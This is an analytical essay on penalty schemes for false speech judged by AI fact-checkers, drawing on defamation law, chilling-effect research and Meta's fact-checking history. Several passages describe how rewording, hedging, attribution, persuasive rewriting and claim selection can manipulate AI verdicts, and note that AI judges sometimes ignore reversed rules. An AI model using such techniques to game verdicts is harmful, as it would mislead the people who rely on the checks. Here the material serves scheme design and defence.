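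X's penalty for undisclosed AI war footage is 90 days without revenue, however serious the violation. A creator who used an AI tool to sharpen a real video faces the same penalty as one who fabricated footage of a battle. Calfee and Craswell's analysis favours a penalty that starts low and rises with the seriousness of the offence. They also warn against the usual advice, used in the table above, to set the penalty by dividing the harm by the chance of catching the offender. That gives the right penalty only in special cases, and where people are already too cautious, the best penalty may be smaller than the harm.

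Their model assumes that people care only about average gains and losses. A large publisher can spread one penalty over thousands of stories, but a freelancer who loses 20,000 may have to give up the work, and will reasonably avoid even a small risk of it. Schemes that charge everyone the same penalty will therefore silence freelancers first.

Every legal process makes mistakes. In *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, Schauer (1978) argued that wrongly suppressing speech usually does more harm than wrongly allowing it, and that courts should therefore choose rules under which more of the mistakes allow speech.

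### How sure to be before punishing

Schauer's argument can be turned into a number. Let H be the harm of penalizing an honest speaker, B the benefit of penalizing a false claim, and q the probability that the claim is false. A penalty does more good than harm only if q × B is greater than (1 − q) × H, which means that q must exceed

H / (H + B).

If a wrong penalty does as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold for imposing a penalty is 50%. Objection's 51% standard therefore makes sense only if you think wrongly marking down a journalist is no worse than letting a false article stand. If a wrong penalty does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold is 80%, and if it does nineteen times as much, the threshold is 95%.

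The threshold should rise with the penalty. A label under a post does its author little harm, so H is small. Taking a year's income from an honest person does far more harm, while taking a year's income from a liar may bring only slightly more benefit than taking a month's. The threshold is also valid only if the model's stated confidence is accurate, and several of the models tested so far are overconfident.

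*Sullivan* shows that a civil penalty can far exceed the criminal fine for the same conduct while carrying fewer safeguards. In 1960 *The New York Times* printed an advertisement by supporters of Martin Luther King that contained several errors about events in Montgomery, Alabama. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner in charge of the police, sued, and a jury awarded him $500,000. The state's criminal libel law allowed a fine of at most $500 and six months in prison. The civil award was a thousand times that fine, and Sullivan won it without proving guilt beyond a reasonable doubt or showing any financial loss. Other officials had filed four more suits over the same advertisement. One had already led to another $500,000 verdict, and the other three sought a total of $2 million.

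Private schemes can have the same problem. A company that calls its penalty a "demonetization" or a "score" may feel free to impose it on weak evidence, however large the loss. If anyone can file a case, ten people can file ten cases over one article. Limiting penalties to one per claim, however many people complain, would keep P in the formula from multiplying.

### What defamation law requires besides falsity

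The Supreme Court overturned the award against the *Times*. It held that a public official who sues over criticism of official conduct must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Lawyers call this "actual malice", though it has nothing to do with spite. The proof must also have "convincing clarity", a higher standard than courts use for most civil claims. The Court later extended the rule to other public figures.

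The *Times* had news stories in its own files that contradicted the advertisement, but its staff had not checked them. The Court held that the stories did not prove the paper knew the advertisement was false, because the knowledge had to be in the minds of the people responsible for publishing it. Those people had relied on the good reputations of the listed sponsors and on a letter from A. Philip Randolph, a respected figure. An AI fact-checker can search an archive like that in seconds and show that contradicting evidence existed, but this does not show whether the speaker had seen it.

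The Court also declined to treat the newspaper's refusal to retract as proof of bad faith. The *Times* had doubted that the advertisement referred to Sullivan and had written to ask for an explanation. Similarly, a speaker who leaves a post up after an AI model flags it may have read the model's reasons and found them wrong, yet some schemes would treat that speaker as knowing the post is false.

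The rule remains law in the United States. In June 2026 the Court refused to hear an appeal by the lawyer Alan Dershowitz that could have led it to reconsider *Sullivan*. Only Justices Thomas and Gorsuch dissented, according to Quinn's *Supreme Court turns away Alan Dershowitz's defamation case against CNN*.

#### Two false stories, two results

In March 2023 the *New York Times* wrongly reported that Kai Spears, a University of Alabama basketball player, was in a car at the scene of a fatal shooting. On August 20, 2026, a jury awarded Spears $9.25 million (Associated Press, *New York Times correction over a college basketball player wrongly named*, 2026). The judge later cut the award to $4.75 million because the punitive damages were too high. The *Times* called the story an honest mistake.

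Sarah Palin, the Republican politician, also sued the *Times* over a falsehood, an editorial that wrongly linked her to a mass shooting, and lost. As Kennedy (2026) explains in *Public figures, private figures and why the difference matters*, a public figure such as Palin must prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth, so an honest mistake can defeat the claim. Spears was a private person, who under Alabama law needs to prove only negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Since the 1974 case *Gertz*, American states have been free to set that lower standard for private people, provided they require some fault. Even a private person must prove knowledge or recklessness to win punitive damages when the subject is of public concern.

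An AI fact-checker would have returned the same verdict, "false", on both articles, and the evidence about fault came from elsewhere. Columbia Journalism Review's *How the New York Times lost a defamation trial* (2026) describes an email that no web search would have found. The paper's standards editor sent it to the sports editors on the evening of March 16, after key figures in the published story had denied it. The standards editor hoped that the sports editors were right and had taken the usual care with an anonymous source. The email became evidence only because the standards editor had removed the company's lawyers from the exchange, so it was no longer legally confidential.

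Even public reporting on the newspaper's conduct could mislead a model. The Associated Press wrote that the *Times* corrected the story "days later", while Columbia Journalism Review, which examined hundreds of pages of documents and news stories, counted 79 days. A model given only the first account would classify the correction as prompt.

#### Who has to prove it

*Philadelphia Newspapers, Inc. v. Hepps* (1986) concerned five newspaper articles linking a chain of beer and snack shops to organised crime. Pennsylvania law required the newspaper to prove that the articles were true. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the chain's owner had to prove them false instead, at least where a newspaper writes on a matter of public concern.

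The Court reasoned that the burden of proof decides a case only when the evidence is unclear. If the speaker bears it, some people will be held liable for true statements they can't prove, while putting it on the person suing lets some false statements go unpunished. Nobody can count the cases of each kind, because nobody knows which of the unclear statements are true. The Court put the burden on the person suing in order to protect true speech.

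English law, by contrast, requires a publisher accused of libel to prove that the report is true, as *Self-censorship on the rise* explains. A scheme's designer can assign the burden of proof without noticing, through the wording of an instruction to a model. Asking "Is this claim supported?" puts the burden on the speaker, while asking "Does the evidence contradict this claim?" puts it on the accuser. Suppose a scheme checks 1,000 claims, of which 700 are clearly true, 100 are clearly false and 200 are unclear. Under the first instruction it may penalize 300 speakers, 200 of them for unclear claims. Under the second it penalizes 100. Baum's situation resembled the English one, since the countdown on the case page pressured the journalist to produce evidence, but a missed deadline should never count as proof that a claim is false.

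#### Lies that harm nobody in particular

Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, told a public meeting in 2007 that he had received the Medal of Honor, which he knew was false. Federal law made lying about military medals a crime. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck the law down by six votes to three, though no majority agreed on the reason. Four justices concluded that falsity alone does not remove constitutional protection, and suggested that the government could publish a database of medal winners so that anyone could expose an impostor. Two others thought that a narrower law might survive, and pointed out that laws against lying usually require something more, such as harm in fraud or an oath in perjury.

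In 2013, Congress passed a narrower law that punishes people who lie about medals to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit. The committee that reviews difficult cases for South Korea's platforms applied a similar distinction, clearing false posts when there was no proof of intent or harm.

*Alvarez* restricts the American government, while a company such as X can still set its own terms. But the threat of losing a year's income probably deters a creator just as much when it comes from a company. The Court's reasons for requiring more than falsity are therefore also useful to companies designing penalties.

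#### A proceeding as a punishment

In 2010 Susan B. Anthony List, an anti-abortion group, planned a billboard accusing Steve Driehaus, an Ohio congressman, of voting for taxpayer-funded abortion because he had voted for the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law. Driehaus complained to the Ohio Elections Commission under a state law against false campaign statements, and a panel found probable cause by two votes to one. The billboard's owner had already refused to display the message after Driehaus's lawyer threatened legal action. Driehaus then lost the election and withdrew the complaint, so the commission never ruled on whether the statement was false.

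In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), all nine justices agreed that the group could challenge the Ohio law without waiting for a prosecution. The Court pointed to the burden of the proceedings themselves, which may require a group to hire lawyers and answer demands for documents in the last days before an election. Anyone could file a complaint, including political opponents, who have none of a prosecutor's professional duties. A federal appeals court struck down the law in 2016.

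The formula for the chilling effect can separate this burden from the penalty by writing the expected loss as p × (C + s × P), where s is the share of flags that end in a penalty. When s is zero, as in the Ohio case, the expected loss is still p × C, so a scheme in which every accused speaker eventually wins can still silence people if winning is expensive.

### What an AI verdict leaves unproved

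A designer can take these cases as a list of things to prove before a serious penalty. An AI verdict covers the first and little else:

| Question | What the AI verdict contributes | Where the remaining proof comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Is the claim false? | A finding with a known error rate | Separate checks by people, at the accuser's burden |
| Did the speaker know, or ignore obvious doubts? | Nothing | Drafts, messages, earlier warnings the speaker had read |
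| Would a careful person have caught the error? | A list of what a search finds now | What a search would have found that day; the speaker's notes and calls |
| Did the speaker mean the implied claim? | A guess at how readers understood it | The speaker's explanation, drafts, choice of headline |
| Did the claim harm anyone? | Nothing | Lost work, threats, expenses |

A jury found for Roy Moore, a former Senate candidate in Alabama, over what an advertisement implied, but a federal appeals court reversed the judgment in 2026. According to a petition in *Moore v. Senate Majority PAC* (2026), the appeals court held that a public figure must prove that the speaker intended to convey the implication. By that standard, the council candidate who posted that murders had doubled, from one to two, would be safe unless someone could prove what the candidate meant to imply.

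Platforms hold some of the missing evidence about what a poster knew. X could check whether an account had viewed the Community Note on a video before posting the video again. This would be much better evidence of knowledge than a second AI verdict, but it would not be conclusive, because the poster might have had good reason to disagree with the note.

Requiring fault also makes editors more likely to publish true stories. Take the editor's story about the council contract, with the original penalty of 20,000. If the scheme flags the story 5% of the time but finds recklessness in only one in ten of those flags, the expected loss is 5% of 4,000 (2,000 plus a tenth of 20,000), or 200, and the editor runs the story. To apply this test, somebody has to read messages and hear explanations, so a scheme can't use it on thousands of posts a day and will have to reserve heavy penalties for a small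 number of cases.

### Measuring the speech that goes missing

The formula gives the effect's direction, but the size of the effect is much harder to establish because a researcher has to count articles that nobody published.

For *An Empirical Analysis of the Chilling Effect*, Renas, Hartmann and Walker wrote in early 1986 to the managing editors of all 1,688 daily newspapers listed in an American trade directory and received 206 usable replies. Each editor read four invented items about public officials, including a political advertisement calling a planning board member the "kingpin" of local pornography and a report of a council meeting at which someone called the mayor a slumlord. The editors rated their willingness to publish each item from 0 to 10 under three rules: a claimant would have to prove actual malice, would have to prove only negligence, or would not have to prove fault (strict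 liability).

Moving from actual malice to negligence made 23.3% to 34.0% of editors less willing to publish, depending on the item, and moving to strict liability made 35.9% to 49.5% less willing. In these figures, a drop of one point on the scale counts the same as a drop of six. The share of editors who were absolutely willing to publish, a stricter measure, fell by 9.7 to 16.5 percentage points under negligence and by 13.6 to 28.7 under strict liability.

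The results match the theory's predictions, but the questions were hypothetical. Renas and colleagues acknowledge that editors may not know how they would behave under a different law, and that only 12.2% replied. Editors might exaggerate the law's influence out of fear or deny it out of pride. The survey also defined the three rules and then asked for three ratings of the same item, so editors could easily guess that the ratings ought to differ. Still, for each item, at least half of the editors were no less willing to publish it even under strict liability.

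Interview evidence is open to similar doubts. Renas and colleagues cite a magazine investigation based on more than 150 interviews with editors and media lawyers, many of whom said that fear of a lawsuit had killed a story. More recently, *Self-censorship on the rise* described British journalists' fear of reporting on people under criminal investigation after a court ruling on privacy. But editors also kill stories for other reasons, such as weak evidence, and blaming the lawyers is more comfortable than admitting to them. The two doctors who said that California's Covid-19 law would change what they told patients also had an interest in saying so, because they were suing to stop it.

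In *Regulation of Speech and Media Coverage of Corruption*, Stanig compared the defamation laws of Mexican states with what local newspapers printed. Papers in states with more repressive laws gave significantly less attention to officials' wrongdoing. A simple comparison could mislead, since a powerful governor might obtain a harsh law and also control the press in other ways. Stanig therefore used instrumental variables, a method that relies on an outside factor that influences the law but affects coverage only through the law. The result depends on that assumption, but this evidence is much stronger than a survey because it rests on published articles.

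Researchers could do a similar study of South Korea's new law against false information. Its higher damages apply only above certain audience sizes, including 100,000 subscribers. Researchers could count the reports on politicians and large companies from channels just above and just below the thresholds, before and after July 2026. If only the channels above the thresholds became more cautious, the law would be the most likely cause.

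### Objections to the chilling argument

Justice Byron White dissented in *Gertz* partly because he did not believe that libel suits by private people kept the press from printing the truth. He wrote that the American press was vigorous and that he knew of "no hard facts" showing such an effect. Some history supports him. Barbas (2021), in *The Press and Libel Before New York Times v. Sullivan*, found that by the 1940s most major American newspapers faced only a handful of libel suits a year and paid little in judgments and settlements, under rules much harsher on publishers than today's. Suits and large awards increased in the 1950s and 1960s, and the Court intervened.

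However, the threat of suits can have a serious chilling effect even when few are filed. Barbas attributes the quiet years partly to "a tactical accommodation of libel law", which may have included leaving things out. *Online chilling effects in England and Wales* reports fewer than 200 formal defamation actions a year, many unrelated to journalism, but court records don't include stories that an editor withdrew after a lawyer's letter. Similarly, a small number of penalties doesn't prove that a scheme is harmless.

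The formula may also leave out part of the chilling effect. Penney (2022) argues in *Understanding Chilling Effects* that deterrence theories are too narrow and that people who feel uncertain or watched conform to what they think others expect. If he is right, a public score such as Objection's Honor Index could make journalists more cautious even if the financial penalty were zero.

Another objection is that false speech silences people too. Norton (2025), in *Fear and Free Speech*, points out that people often speak less when a speaker makes them fear for their physical safety. Not every false claim creates physical danger, but one that names someone as a criminal can. Spears said that after the *Times* story, basketball fans shouted "murderer". A designer who counts only the speech that penalties suppress will set penalties too low for false accusations against private people, who have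 few ways to respond. For this reason, American law makes it easier for private people to win defamation suits.

Penalties may also change what readers believe. *The Credibility Effect* (Arbel, 2022) reports an experiment in which 200 people judged a randomized set of statements from television, newspapers and other media. Defamation law made them trust reports more, which is useful when a report is true, but false reports gained trust as well. It also made them more suspicious of people who had not sued. Under a scheme like Objection's, a falsehood that no one challenged could become more convincing, and Michael Sackler's decision not to file would have looked like an admission. These were laboratory judgments about short statements, so they may not carry over to readers who don't know or care what the law is.

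White's objection weakens the case for very strong protection more than the case for some protection. Nobody has shown that a scheme must require actual malice rather than negligence, but Renas and colleagues found a chilling effect at each step down from actual malice. A designer who can't measure this effect should keep the penalty low enough that misjudging the effect in either direction does little damage.

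### Unnamed witnesses

Stories from confidential sources are very valuable to the public but also likely to be flagged. In the earlier factory example, two employees say their employer hides injuries. Suppose that a model using a ranking like Objection's, which puts official records above unnamed sources, flags true stories of this kind 40% of the time. Even with the moderate penalty of 5,000 and the defence cost of 2,000, the expected loss would be 2,800, and the story would have to be very profitable for the newspaper to risk publishing it.

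The reporter could lower the risk by naming the employees. But they gain nothing from the article and could lose their jobs. If one of them earns 40,000 a year and sees a 30% chance of being dismissed and spending a year without work, speaking openly has an expected cost of 12,000. The evidence rule therefore leads two sensible people who were never parties to the case to say nothing, and the reporter never hears about the injuries.

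The ranking also weighs evidence badly. A document helps to decide a question only if it would look different depending on the answer. A factory that hides its injuries and a factory that has none both have clean logs, so a clean log is no help in distinguishing them, however official it is. Suppose that an employee is three times as likely to allege concealment if it happened as if it didn't. Starting from even odds, allegations from two employees with independent knowledge raise the odds of concealment to nine to one, a probability of 90%. If both are repeating the same rumour, they count as one witness and the probability is 75%.

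The Spears story, however, relied on one anonymous source, who was wrong. Courthouse News reported an allegation that another source had given the *Times* contrary information. During the case, the Alabama Supreme Court narrowed the state law that lets reporters keep their sources secret, so that Spears could learn more about how the newspaper had checked the story. Someone who is falsely accused needs a way to test the accuser's evidence, and a court can order disclosure under supervision. A company running an AI panel has no comparable power, and sources have little reason to trust it with their names.

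In *Hepps*, the reporters had used a Pennsylvania law to withhold their sources, which made it harder for the shop owner to prove the articles false. The Supreme Court still required him to prove it. A penalty scheme would follow the same principle if it exempted stories that depend on witnesses it can't examine. If a penalty is unavoidable, an independent lawyer bound to secrecy could confirm that the witnesses exist, that they were in a position to know and that they did not get the story from each other. The model would receive the lawyer's answers without the names.

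Without such a rule, the model's measured error rate may fall as the damage grows. Suppose there are 1,000 true stories, of which 900 rest on documents and 100 on unnamed witnesses. If the model wrongly flags 1% of the documented stories and 40% of the others, it flags 49 true stories, an error rate of 4.9%. Once newspapers stop publishing stories from unnamed witnesses, it flags nine out of 900, and the error rate falls to 1%. The operators could report this as a nearly fivefold improvement, although the model has not changed. To catch this, they should record what share of the articles they check relies on unnamed sources, starting before the first penalty, and investigate if that share falls.

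## Pressure on borderline claims

People react both to the size of a penalty and to the point at which it starts. A large penalty can lead an editor to cut a councillor's name to lower the risk of a flag. If the label "false" costs a speaker three months' income and "misleading" costs nothing, the speaker will push for "misleading" and the speaker's opponents will push for "false". Neither side gains much by arguing over claims that are plainly true or plainly false.

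Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has run the longest test of truth verdicts that carry penalties, starting in December 2016. Independent fact-checking organisations rate posts, and Meta decides the consequences. The table summarises Meta's rules outside the United States, as given in its *How fact-checking works* and *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content*.

| Rating | Reach of the post | Ads and recommendations | If the account does it repeatedly |
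|---|---|---|---|
| False or Altered | Much lower | Barred | For 90 days, less reach for all its posts; pages, groups and websites also lose income and advertising |
| Partly False | Somewhat lower | Barred | No account penalty listed |
| Missing Context | Generally unchanged | Barred | No account penalty listed |
| Satire or True | Unchanged | Unaffected | None |

Suppose a page earns 3,000 a month and one more "False" would trigger the account penalty. That rating would cost the page about 9,000, while "Partly False" would reduce the audience of one post. The evidence for the two ratings may differ by one word in a headline. Human checkers disagree most in this part of the scale, so a protest has a fair chance of success. When Rappler reported on the introduction of "Missing Context", it gave the example of a post that said a programme's funding had been "zeroed out" when it had only been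 reduced. Another checker could fairly call that post false.

A speaker who stops just short of "false" may gain readers as well as avoid the penalty. According to Packt Hub, Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with a post the closer it comes to breaking Facebook's rules, wherever the company draws the line. He was describing content rules in general.

### How far people will move

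Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe this behaviour as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule f that accepts a case (+1) or rejects it (−1). Contestant starts with a case x, can change it into y at a cost c(x, y), and chooses the y that maximises

f(y) − c(x, y).

A Contestant receives −1 if rejected and +1 if accepted, so a rejected Contestant changes only if it can become acceptable for a cost of less than 2. Under a penalty scheme, the gain is the avoided penalty, so a speaker rewords a claim whenever rewording costs less than the penalty.

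Suppose an AI checker scores posts from 0 (plainly true) to 100 (plainly false), and every post that scores 60 or more is false. Authors know that a score of 60 or more brings a penalty of 1,000. Softening a post costs its author 50 in lost audience for each point it takes off the score. An author whose post scores 70 can bring it just under 60 for about 500 and avoid the 1,000 penalty. At 80, rewording costs as much as the penalty, so the author leaves the post alone. If 400 false posts are spread evenly between 60 and 100, 200 of them avoid the penalty through rewording.

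An author will move a claim's score by up to the penalty divided by the cost per point, which is 20 points here. Doubling the penalty to 2,000 doubles that distance, and nearly all 400 then escape the penalty. Authors will also move further if rewording costs less, and a language model can produce twenty milder versions of a sentence in seconds. An operator can detect this by plotting the scores. A cluster of posts at 58 and 59 with a gap just above 60 suggests that authors know the threshold.

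Jury can respond by moving the cut-off. If the penalty starts at 40, an author who began at 60 has to spend 1,000 to escape it and gains nothing, so the scheme again penalizes all 400 false posts. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) proves that, among simple scoring rules, shifting the cut-off this way is the best an operator can do when each unit of change has a fixed cost.

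Honest authors bear the cost of the shift. If 200 acceptable posts score between 40 and 60, their authors now have to reword them at an average cost of 500, or 100,000 in total, without making them any more accurate. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) calls this the "social burden", meaning the expected cost of passing for people who deserve to pass.

A penalty scheme should encourage some rewording. If a candidate replaces "murders doubled because the mayor cut the police" with "murders rose from one to two", readers are better informed. Rewording becomes gaming when it lowers the score but leaves readers believing the same false thing.

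### Questions, hints and quotes

The town council candidate from the earlier example might want voters to believe that the police chief hid a murder. Each of these versions leaves roughly that impression:

| Version | The candidate's defence |
|---|---|
| "The police chief hid the second murder." | Needs evidence |
| "Did the police chief hide the second murder?" | "I only asked." |
| "Funny that we heard about the second murder after the budget vote." | The dates are right |
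| "Residents tell me the police chief hid the second murder." | Residents did say so |

Courts in the English tradition generally treat people who repeat a defamatory accusation as if they had made it, so attributing the accusation to a resident offers little protection in a lawsuit. Attribution works much better against software that takes the sentence literally and checks only whether a resident said it. But a stricter scheme that treats every question as an accusation will also punish a reporter who asks because nobody knows the answer.

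*How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, 2026) measures how much wording alone affects an AI verdict. The researchers asked 11 openly available models whether tables and figures from scientific papers supported particular claims, then had a language model rewrite the claims in several styles. Most models stayed about as accurate. But a more cautious tone made all 11 more likely to call a claim supported, even when the evidence refuted it. For refuted claims, the average probability of a "supported" verdict rose by 2.4 to 9 percentage points. Inserting a single cautious word, such as "approximately", raised it by 1.4 to 3.7 points.

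Part of that shift is reasonable, because "about 9.4%" is harder to refute than "9.4%", and human reviewers thought that roughly 18% of sampled rewrites no longer meant quite the same thing. Under a 51% standard like Objection's, a shift of a few points could change the verdict on a claim that a model rates 55% likely to be false, but not on an obvious falsehood.

Attribution also affects how much weight models give to evidence. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models from several companies a new fact about an everyday scene, introduced either as something they had learned or with the words "Someone said that". In 13 of 15 set-ups, the model's estimate moved 2.0 to 8.9 points less with the second wording. Giving hearsay less weight is sensible, though nobody knows how much less it should get. But in a penalty case, an investigator could weaken an employee's evidence by summarising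 it as "an employee said that the log was altered" when the employee had handed over the altered log.

In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) found that small models made many more mistakes on claims rewritten with persuasive techniques than on neutral paraphrases.

The operator's wording of the rule also matters. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) describes earlier research in which experimenters reversed the meaning of a judging rule and the AI judge often kept its verdict. An operator who tests a verdict by rewording the claim should therefore reword the rule too, and penalize nobody if the verdict changes. With five wordings, this check takes five times as much computing but almost no staff time, and it leaves some falsehoods unpunished.

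### Choosing which claims get checked

Opponents can influence who is penalized by choosing which claims to report. Suppose politicians A and B each make 100 claims a month, 10 of them false, and an account loses its income after five "false" verdicts in a month. A's supporters report all 100 of B's claims, while B's supporters report only 20 of A's, picked at random. Even if the checker never makes a mistake, B receives ten "false" verdicts and loses the income, while A receives about two and keeps it. A test of the checker's accuracy would not reveal this unequal treatment.

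In October 2023, X decided that posts with a Community Note would earn nothing. Chaitin, in *Elon Musk Cuts Monetization For X Posts Corrected By Community Notes*, quotes a user who responded by asking whether people would now use notes as a weapon. Another user suggested giving the lost revenue to whoever wrote the note, which would have paid people to find fault with popular posts.

Birdwatch Archive (2024) contains a proposed note from November 1, 2024 that includes the words "Note needed for demonetization". Its only two links lead to news stories about the revenue rule. The form offers reasons such as a factual error, missing context or manipulated media, but the writer selected only "other". The note gave readers no information about the post. This single example shows that the motive to demonetize exists, but not how common it is. X's rating system also limits such notes, because one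 political camp can't easily publish a note on its own.

User reports can hurt a speaker even if no fact-checker upholds them. Meta's software looks for signs of misinformation, such as "false information" flags and comments expressing disbelief, and Meta may show a post to fewer people until a fact-checker has reviewed it. A group that organises enough flags and sceptical comments might therefore reduce a post's audience for a few days, which is often most of the time that people would be reading it.

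In October 2021 Instagram warned users who tried to tag Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, that its account had posted false content. The restriction lasted two weeks. Cochrane suspected that someone had reported it over a review of ivermectin (Coombes and Davies, 2022, *Facebook versus the BMJ*), but Instagram never explained its reasons.

Complainants have still more control when they pay to have a claim examined, because they choose the claim. Suppose an accurate article contains 50 checkable statements, and a panel of models has a 2% chance of wrongly marking each one false. If those chances are independent, the panel will mark at least one statement false 64% of the time (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Objection used publicly available versions of chatbots, so a complainant could test every statement on them first and pay the fee of $2,000 or more only for the one most likely to fail.

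A scheme could reduce this advantage by also checking a random sample of the article's other statements and publishing the whole result, such as "one of 20 statements false". The complainant would then pay for a less useful verdict, so the operator would probably lose customers.

### Arguing over one word

Once a claim is under review, the parties lobby the checker. In September 2018 the left-leaning news site ThinkProgress published an article headlined "Brett Kavanaugh said he would kill Roe v. Wade last week". Kavanaugh was then a US Supreme Court nominee, and *Roe v. Wade* was the 1973 ruling that established a right to abortion. *The Weekly Standard*, a conservative magazine and one of Facebook's five American fact-checkers, rated the article "false" because Kavanaugh had never said so.

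ThinkProgress' *Facebook's idea of 'fact-checking'* defends the headline. At the hearing, Kavanaugh had endorsed a legal test for deciding which rights the Constitution protects, and in 2017 he had said that *Roe* was inconsistent with that test. ThinkProgress argues that these two statements together communicated his intention to overrule *Roe*, and that dictionaries allow "say" to mean "communicate". The site got 10% to 15% of its readers from Facebook, and Zuckerberg had written that posts rated false lose 80% of their future traffic. Facebook also warned groups that had shared the article that pages sharing it could lose reach and income.

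On the other side, Poynter's *America's always-on partisan goggles* (2018) notes that the magazine judged only the literal claim, not whether Kavanaugh would overturn *Roe*. Fact-checkers become pedantic when they read claims too literally and start guessing when they rely too much on context. Facebook told ThinkProgress to take its complaint to the magazine. TheBlaze's *Liberal Slate defends Facebook's demotion of negative Kavanaugh article after controversy erupts* (2018) relays a report that the magazine offered to withdraw the rating if ThinkProgress changed its headline. The site had not changed it by the time of the report.

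Kavanaugh voted to overturn *Roe* in 2022, which supports the article's reasoning, but the headline was still false as most people use the word "said". The problem was that one rating covered both the reasoning and the headline. By 2020, according to Rappler, Facebook's list of ratings included "false headline", which fits this case better. The rating also did less harm than ThinkProgress feared. CJR reported that the story still drew about three times the site's average traffic on Facebook, though the dispute may have attracted some of those readers.

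Activists also put pressure on fact-checkers' reputations. Poynter (2018) describes a project in which the Media Research Center, a conservative group, graded fact-checkers' verdicts. The group labeled verdicts that cast Democrats in a bad light "The Real Deal" and those that supported Democrats' statements "Fully Fake".

#### The BMJ and Lead Stories

On November 2, 2021, *The BMJ*, a leading medical journal, published an investigation of Ventavia, a company that helped run the main trial of Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine. A former employee, Brook Jackson, had supplied documents showing poor research practices. Eight days later Lead Stories, an American company that Meta paid to check facts, rated the article "Missing Context".

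*Lead Stories' Response To BMJ Open Letter* (Miller, 2021) gives the company's case. The journal's headline did not mention that the allegations concerned three of the trial's 153 sites, and anti-vaccine activists were sharing the article as proof that the whole trial was a fraud. Lead Stories had asked Ventavia, Pfizer and the US drug regulator for their side, while the journal's article included no response from them. The "Missing Context" label is for material that is true but may mislead, and Miller called it the lightest measure available, with no effect on traffic or advertising revenue.

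Coombes and Davies reply in *The BMJ* that Lead Stories never identified an error. It nevertheless put "hoax-alert" in its article's web address and stamped "Flaws Reviewed" over a picture of the journal's page. It also counted Jackson's tweets about vaccine policy as missing context, although they have no bearing on whether the documents were accurate. Some readers could not share the investigation at all. Facebook told one man that his posts might become less visible, and told the administrators of a private group that a post linking to the article was "partly false", a harsher rating than Lead Stories had given it. The journal complained to Lead Stories, Meta and the International Fact-Checking Network, but the label was still there more than two months later.

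Lead Stories had a point about the headline, and a sentence giving the number of sites would have helped readers. But along with the context, the journal's readers received messages from Facebook that implied a threat of restrictions, although Miller believed the label carried none. A scheme's designer can catch this mismatch before launch by sending each label to a test account and reading the resulting messages.

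### Why Meta's American programme ended

Meta extended the penalties over time. In August 2017 it banned advertising by pages that repeatedly shared false stories (Shukla and Lyons, 2017, *Blocking Ads From Pages that Repeatedly Share False News*). In May 2021 it began reducing the reach of individuals' accounts as well (Facebook, 2021, *Taking Action Against People Who Repeatedly Share Misinformation*).

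Meta's software applied each rating to far more posts than fact-checkers could review themselves. When they rated one post, the software searched for identical and nearly identical copies, applied the same notice to them and could reduce their reach too. Meta generally left alone posts that made a similar claim in different words, because a small change in wording can change whether a claim is true. This protected people like John Stossel, whose claim about the main cause of the California fires resembled a cruder one. It also let hoaxers escape a rating by rewording their posts. Čejková, in *Meta's Shifting Response to AI‑Generated Misinformation*, describes flagged material returning in slightly altered forms, and an account that resumed posting after sharing a fabricated news report about a Czech cardiologist's death.

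Enforcement was also weaker than the rules suggest. The non-profit What to Fix and the Bosnian fact-checking organisation Raskrinkavanje studied 290 Facebook pages in Bosnia that Meta's partner had fact-checked at least ten times. At least 51 had at some point belonged to a programme that paid them. Desmarais (2026) reports in *Banned but still paid* that 84% of the accounts Meta restricted later regained access to payments, more than half of them within a month. What to Fix's *Demonetizing Repeat Disinformers* (2026) reports that Meta invited accounts with as many as 464 fact-checks into its newest payment programme. The researchers had to piece the payments together from public disclosures, and one country may not be typical, but these pages faced much less risk than *The BMJ*'s readers feared.

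On January 7, 2025, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. He said "it's just too many mistakes and too much censorship" (Hendrix, 2025, *Transcript*). By April, Meta had said it would stop reducing the reach of fact-checked posts for Americans, except for certain hoaxes, and stop counting ratings against American accounts. Notes written by volunteers replaced the fact-checkers in the United States, while the programme continued in other countries. Politics may have influenced the timing, since Donald Trump returned to office 13 days later and his allies had long accused fact-checkers of bias.

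The complaint about mistakes has some force if it refers to cases such as those of ThinkProgress, Stossel and *The BMJ*, which all arose near the line between labels. But ending the programme also removed the penalties for outright fabrication. Indicator found that Meta was afterwards paying Americans to produce viral hoaxes through its own payment scheme. One of them, Christopher Blair, describes a network of hoax pages as satire. Facebook had once mistakenly flagged a joke about CNN and a washing machine by the satirical site The Babylon Bee and cut its reach, though it later removed the flag. An exemption for satire protects The Babylon Bee, but Blair can also claim it. Meta could have met much of the criticism by keeping penalties for fabrications and attaching none to the milder ratings.

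### What the remedies cost

A graded penalty reduces the benefit of getting a post just under the threshold. In the example with 400 false posts, suppose the penalty rises by 25 for each point above 60, up to 1,000 at a score of 100. Lowering the score by a point still costs an author 50 but now saves only 25, so authors have no reason to reword a post just to escape the penalty. A two-point variation in the model's score also changes the penalty by at most 50, when it could previously change it by 1,000. The drawback is that the author of a falsehood scoring 62 faces almost no penalty. Graded penalties also need a score that rises steadily with falsehood, and many models' confidence is unreliable. Meta grades its penalties for single posts, but its account penalty begins abruptly, so much of the pressure on borderline claims remains.

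Another remedy is a wide "no verdict" band, in which the scheme adds context but penalizes nobody. If the penalty in the example starts at 80, honest authors with awkwardly worded posts are much less likely to be penalized. But the fixed penalty of 1,000 then gives almost every author between 80 and 100 a reason to reword their post so that it falls within the band. Halving the penalty would help, because authors more than 10 points above the line would no longer gain by rewording.

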